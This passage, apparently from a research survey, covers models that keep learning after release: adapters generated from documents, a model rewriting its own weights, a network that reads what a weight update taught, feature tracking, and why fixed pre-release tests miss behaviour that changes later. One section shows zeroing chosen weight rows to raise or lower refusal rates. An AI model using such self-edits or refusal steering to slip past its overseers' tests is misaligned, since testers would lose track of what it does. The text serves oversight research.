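Shorter steps didn't solve the larger problem either. On the first 736 jobs, the average score was 0.297 with full steps, 0.320 with steps a tenth as long, and 0.210 with no updates. Delay may be part of the reason. After two batches, every result the model had received from pandas was "other", and it then had to predict 37 new jobs, of which 24 succeeded and 13 were cancelled. Updating on recent results helps only if the next jobs resemble those that just finished.

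Zou and Donz also describe Orbit-1B, a released model that includes this learner. By default, A and B stay at their trained values, and only its stored records change.

### Weights generated from a document

Teaching a model the contents of a document by gradient descent can take minutes. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight changes in one pass. The frozen language model first reads the document. The hypernetwork then turns the activations at each layer into a small, low-rank change BA to one of that layer's matrices. A set of such changes is called an adapter.

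Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork by comparing two copies of the language model on the same questions. One copy had the document in its prompt, and the other had only the adapter. They adjusted the hypernetwork to make the second copy's answers more like the first's. Mazzawi and colleagues had a similar aim when they replaced prompts with patches, but they had to fit a new patch for each instruction, whereas a trained hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a document that was not in its training data.

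On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model with only the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second, while fitting one to generated questions took more than 100 seconds. In a simpler test, the model had to give a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. Its answers were nearly perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256.

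The program splits a long document into chunks and generates an adapter for each, so the total change to a matrix is a sum:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ + …

The order of the chunks does not affect this sum, and you can remove a chunk by subtracting its term, which is much simpler than removing one example from a course of gradient descent. The hypernetwork also has no optimiser memory during use, since its own weights stay frozen.

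An adapter's other effects on the model are harder to determine. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the hypernetwork may have learned to assume that every later question concerns the document, because every question in training did. An adapter for a tax guide might then affect answers about cooking. The training data also does not show the limits of what an adapter can carry. When the researchers generated adapters from the activations of a model that can process images, a text-only model using them identified the objects in photographs 75% of the time, choosing from ten classes, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had trained on any images.

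### A model that edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 language models access to their own weights. The largest model has 27 billion parameters. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and wrote Python code to read and replace its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, to test an edit or look at its activations. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so every change came from code the model had written.

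Many of the model's wrong answers were unfinished, often because it repeated itself until it hit the token limit. In one session, it averaged its activations at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't, and took the direction u from one average to the other. It then reduced what the layer's two output matrices write along that direction:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

For example, if u is (1, 0), this multiplies the first row of W by 0.95 and leaves the second row unchanged. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

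In a later series of eight sessions, the software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, and accuracy rose 6.6 points to 63.8%.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. If the sessions were independent, three edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful edit to itself, but not that it can keep improving through a series of edits. Fan and colleagues leave it to future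 work to let an edited model run the next session, in which case the way it chooses edits could also change.

The smaller models did badly. The two-billion-parameter model made no edits, the four-billion model withdrew its edits after they broke it, and the nine-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each size had only about one session on this task, so these results are weak evidence for Fan and colleagues' claim that the ability emerges with scale.

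Another of their tests shows that inspecting weights can reveal some faults. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with very large random numbers, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest entry in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model capped the extreme entries in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%. The fault was visible in a single snapshot because healthy weights don't contain such extreme values, but most of what a model learns in use is not so obvious in the weights.

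An edit made in a few lines of code is at least easy to log. Anyone reading the log can see that a bias went up by 0.5, but you have to run the model to find out that it now finishes more of its answers.

### Reading a weight difference

The most direct way to find out what an update taught a model would be to read it from the weight difference. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a language model to do this. For each of 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours, such as answering in a certain way, they trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on examples for 64 steps and kept only the weight difference. They used only facts that the model could give after this training but not before.

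The Reader began as another copy of the same model. In each training episode, the program added one weight difference to the Reader's weights and asked a neutral question like "what did you just learn?" The Reader had to reply with the fact or behaviour, without seeing any of the examples used to teach it. The program then computed the training gradient, removed the difference and updated only the Reader's own weights. In a quarter of the episodes, the program instead added nothing or random noise, and the correct reply was that there was nothing to report. Without these controls, the Reader would learn to produce a plausible fact every time.

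On updates that were not in its training data, the Reader correctly described 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours at least once when given 100 attempts at each. Even for that 2% of facts, someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick out a correct description from the 100 attempts.

The differences contain more information than those figures show. The Reader assigned the correct description a higher probability when it carried the matching update than when it carried another update of the same type. The gap was 0.1255 in log probability per token, which makes a correct description of 20 tokens about 12 times as likely. An investigator who suspects that an update taught a model one of a few specific things might therefore learn more by comparing the probabilities the Reader assigns to descriptions of them than by asking it an open question, but Chen and colleagues didn't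 test this.

They used the Reader to choose which weights to change. They took the gradient of a sentence stating that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests, and used it to find rows of the original model's matrices to set to zero. Removing 0.5% of the rows raised refusals of harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%. Using a sentence that stated the opposite lowered refusals to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model, which had not learned to read updates, did not separate raising refusals from lowering them. The Reader had therefore learned something about where such behaviour lies in the weights, even though it can rarely describe an update.

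Live updates would be harder to interpret. Each of Chen and colleagues' weight differences comes from one fact or behaviour, learned from a known starting point, whereas a day of user data contains thousands of facts and behaviours to learn at once. Comparing two snapshots also misses any change that was reversed between them. If the one-weight learner starts at 0 and receives (1, 2), its weight rises to 1. If it then receives (1, −1), the weight returns to 0. Snapshots taken before and after both updates would be identical, though the learner gave different answers in between.

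### Following features from one version to the next

You can also learn little from a weight difference about how the model's internal representations have changed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a crosscoder. A crosscoder takes the activations that several versions of a model produce for the same input and translates them into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then reconstructs each version's activations from that list, using a separate set of directions for each version. This lets you see which direction represents a given feature, such as one that responds to image backgrounds, in each version.

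In this picture, a network can lose a feature in several ways. Its direction can rotate towards another feature's, so that the two interfere. Its vector can shrink, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Or the feature can remain intact while later layers go on looking for it in its old place. They measure how cleanly the network represents feature i by

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the feature's vector and the sum includes i itself. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first has a value of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If it fades to (0.5, 0), the value falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09), or about 0.41. The angle between the two features hasn't changed, but the faded one is now harder to pick out. Perpendicular features would keep a value of 1 at any length above zero.

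Masip and colleagues trained a small image classifier on five tasks in a row, each with two classes of CIFAR-10 images and its own output layer. They repeated this with four random seeds and trained one crosscoder per seed. Accuracy on old tasks fell as the network learned new ones. The vectors of the features that had mattered most for those old tasks had shrunk, but the features didn't overlap much more than before.

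Masip and colleagues built new output layers from the features' current directions to test whether accuracy had dropped because the old layers relied on outdated directions. The new layers restored accuracy on the first task but helped very little on the others, so fading seems to be the main cause of the drop for most tasks. In earlier layers, the features became clearer as training went on. The features overlapped more when all the tasks shared one output layer, so the result depends on the set-up. The team calls its findings preliminary. A crosscoder's features are approximations, and nobody has tested how far these conclusions would change with a different crosscoder.

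The method could track a deployed model across updates. But the crosscoder takes as input the activations of every version it covers, so each new version would require at least some further training.

### Putting earlier parts back

A crosscoder can show that part of the network has changed, but you need an intervention to find out whether the change matters. Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, recorded 13 complete training runs of small transformers built with nanoGPT, a simple training program. In later models from these runs, Wang replaced one of four components with its version from just before the model acquired an ability and left everything else in place. Accuracy fell in all 52 of these rollbacks, and restoring the newer component brought back exactly the original outputs.

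The exact restoration is expected of a deterministic program. The fall in accuracy shows that the model depends on the newer component, but not that the ability is stored there. Components develop together, so an old one may no longer work with the others.

How much of a model's improvement is due to a change in one weight can depend on its other weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. Training moves a from 1 to 2 and b from 2 to 3, so the output for an input of 1 improves from 2 to 6. Rolling back only a lowers the output to 3, a loss of 3, and rolling back only b lowers it to 4, a loss of 2. These losses add up to 5, but the total improvement was 4. Putting the new a into the old model raises the output by 2, not 3, because b is still 2. Wang found the same kind of dependence when he switched off components one at a time and in pairs. In all 138 comparisons he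 made at each stage, the effect of switching off two components together differed from the sum of their separate effects.

Wang also applied the same weight update to different versions of a model and got different changes in behaviour. Applying half of an update didn't reliably produce half its effect, and sometimes a small part of an update moved the output in the opposite direction from the whole. It is therefore risky to judge an update apart from the model that receives it. However, a second-order approximation that used the current weights and the complete update correctly predicted, in 91.4% of 5,088 cases, whether the right answer would rank first after the update.

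These are results from one researcher's preprint about very small models, with shorter follow-up tests on an image classifier and an image generator.

### What a developer would have to save

The three analyses need different records, and continuing the learning process exactly needs more than any of them:

| Aim | Snapshots | Data | Optimiser memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a weight difference | before and after, plus a Reader built from the same model | not needed | not needed |
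| Track features | every version to be compared | a common set of inputs, including old kinds | not needed |
| Roll back a component | the present version and the earlier one | test inputs | not needed |
| Repeat or continue the learning | one complete state | all feedback, in order of arrival | needed |

Saving what the model computes isn't enough for the last aim. Zou and Donz prove this with a learner in which A and B are single numbers and the loss is their product, BA. If B is 0, the product is 0 whatever A is, so a model with A = 1 gives the same answers as a model with A = 2. A gradient step then leaves A unchanged and changes B by −ηA. With η = 0.1, the product becomes −0.1 in the first model and −0.4 in the second, so models that gave the same answers before the step have learned different amounts from the same data.

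Delayed feedback adds to what must be saved. In the job-prediction study, the program had to save the random-number state, a record of which results had arrived, and the prompt for each prediction still awaiting its result. Rebuilding those prompts later would have put newer information into them, so the model would have trained on prompts that differed from the ones it had answered.

With all this saved, a developer can measure the effect of one batch by replaying the learning without it. This takes far more effort than deleting a text note from an agent's memory.

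### Learning inside a released file

Some developers might prefer to limit what an update can change. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models released in 4-bit form. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights, so the original weights must be rounded. If the available values are 0.1 apart, 0.3 stands for every weight between 0.25 and 0.35, and the file can't record where in that range, called a cell, the original weight was.

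In-cell learning uses this unused room. The running model's weight is

ŵ + M·tanh(z)

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the furthest the weight may move, and training adjusts z. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can move the weight out of its cell. A weight stored as 0.3 might become 0.34, which still rounds to 0.3. If you round all the updated weights with the original scales, you get the released codes back. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the released model exactly.

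Liu and colleagues checked this on up to 24 billion weights at once. In two long sequences of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell, but re-rounding the model on a schedule prevented this. The method taught published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models 83 to 99% of a set of real facts.

That success already shows that the guarantee does little to limit changes in behaviour. Small movements add up across a layer. If an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and every weight moves by 0.04 in the direction that matches its input, the output changes by 40. A cruder version of the method trains freely and then moves each weight to the nearest point in its cell. After a training run that had already gone wrong, this put every weight back inside its cell, but the model's perplexity was about 2.1 million, compared with 11 or 29, depending on the text, for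 the 4-bit reference model.

Liu and colleagues call the updated model "a different function" and don't claim that the released model's test results still apply to it. The guarantee covers only identifying the released version and returning to it. Inspecting the 4-bit file alone won't reveal what the model has learned since release.

The cells also run out of room. In one group of experiments, the model could learn only about two to three and a half times as much from a sequence of updates as from the first task alone. The developer can then round the updated weights to a new 4-bit file and start again, but that is a new release, with up to a third of the codes changed. Mixing old material into each new task largely prevented forgetting. In one sequence of six tasks, the model retained at least 94% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, but it learned new tasks less well, and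 its score on them fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over the sequence.

### What tests before release show

Developers usually test a model before release on a fixed set of tasks, which treats the model as static. Once the weights change, as fast weights that carry over between sessions do, the results describe only the model's starting state.

How serious this is depends partly on whether the updates are bounded. An update process is bounded if it stays within a limit fixed in advance, however long the model keeps learning. A model that takes at most two gradient steps before resetting is bounded in time, and testers can try many different pairs of steps. A model that retrains on its users' data every few hours and never resets is unbounded, so no test of fixed length covers all its future versions.

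A bound on one quantity may leave others unbounded. In-cell learning bounds each weight but not the behaviour. The rank of LARC's correction never exceeds four, but multiplying B by 1,000 makes the correction 1,000 times larger without changing its rank. To be useful for safety, a bound has to limit something that testers can connect to the model's behaviour. A short learning period followed by a reset does this best among the cases here.

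### Testing a course of learning

A developer could test a model as it learns rather than testing one snapshot. The developer would run the release candidate with its real update program on a realistic stream of data, repeat the tests at intervals, and run the same tests on a frozen copy. As with the random networks whose connections kept changing, the frozen copy can't stand in for the system that goes on learning, but comparing the two shows what the learning has changed.

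Zou and Donz's replay is a small example. The model scores 0.127 when tested with its starting weights and 0.181 with updates switched on. Their shuffled feedback is useful because it shows whether an effect depends on the feedback's content or comes from changing the weights at all.

The data streams should include some that look harmless. In one of Wang's experiments, small models received only correct feedback, but the mix of skills it covered varied. When all the feedback concerned one skill, accuracy on the other skills was 39 percentage points lower than with balanced feedback. Rebalancing the feedback brought accuracy back to 99.5%. Users who mostly reward one kind of answer could produce a similar imbalance without anyone making a mistake. For models with adapters, the equivalent test is to ask questions unrelated to the document.

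This testing takes a lot of computing time. The job-prediction study used about 3.7 hours, including some aborted runs, for a single stream of jobs and a model that is tiny by current standards. Ten batches of data can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so testers can only try a sample of them. A recorded stream also leaves out users' reactions to the model. The outcome of a software test doesn't depend on a model's prediction, but an autocomplete model changes the code that people write, and that code then becomes training data.

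If all users share a single model, the developer could reasonably test each new version before release instead of relying on this analysis, provided the tests are fast enough. If a new version appears every two hours and the full tests take a day, the results always describe a model that is 12 versions old. Testing every version also fails for systems that keep separate weights for each user, since there may be millions of versions.

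Checking each version only against the one before can also miss a slow decline. If the rule allows a drop of half a point, 20 acceptable updates can lower the score by ten points. Liu and colleagues' results contain a mild case of this. Each time they re-rounded a model into a new file, its average score on four standard tests fell by an amount too small to distinguish from noise. Over five such events, the average loss was 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.24. Comparing every version with the original release as well would reveal this trend.

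For very simple learners, a proof can replace the tests. Suppose the one-weight learner starts at 0 and every pair obeys y = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Each update multiplies the weight's distance from its ideal value, 2, by a number between 0.5 and 1, so the weight stays between 0 and 2, whichever of these pairs arrive and in whatever order.

Zou and Donz give the corresponding condition for their learner. A gradient step is certain to reduce the error on its own batch if the learning rate is below 2/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change along the step. Nobody has a value of L for a language model, and the failed first batch shows that a step chosen without one can be too long. Even if L were known, the condition would guarantee a lower error only on the batch that produced the step, not on the 37 jobs that came next.
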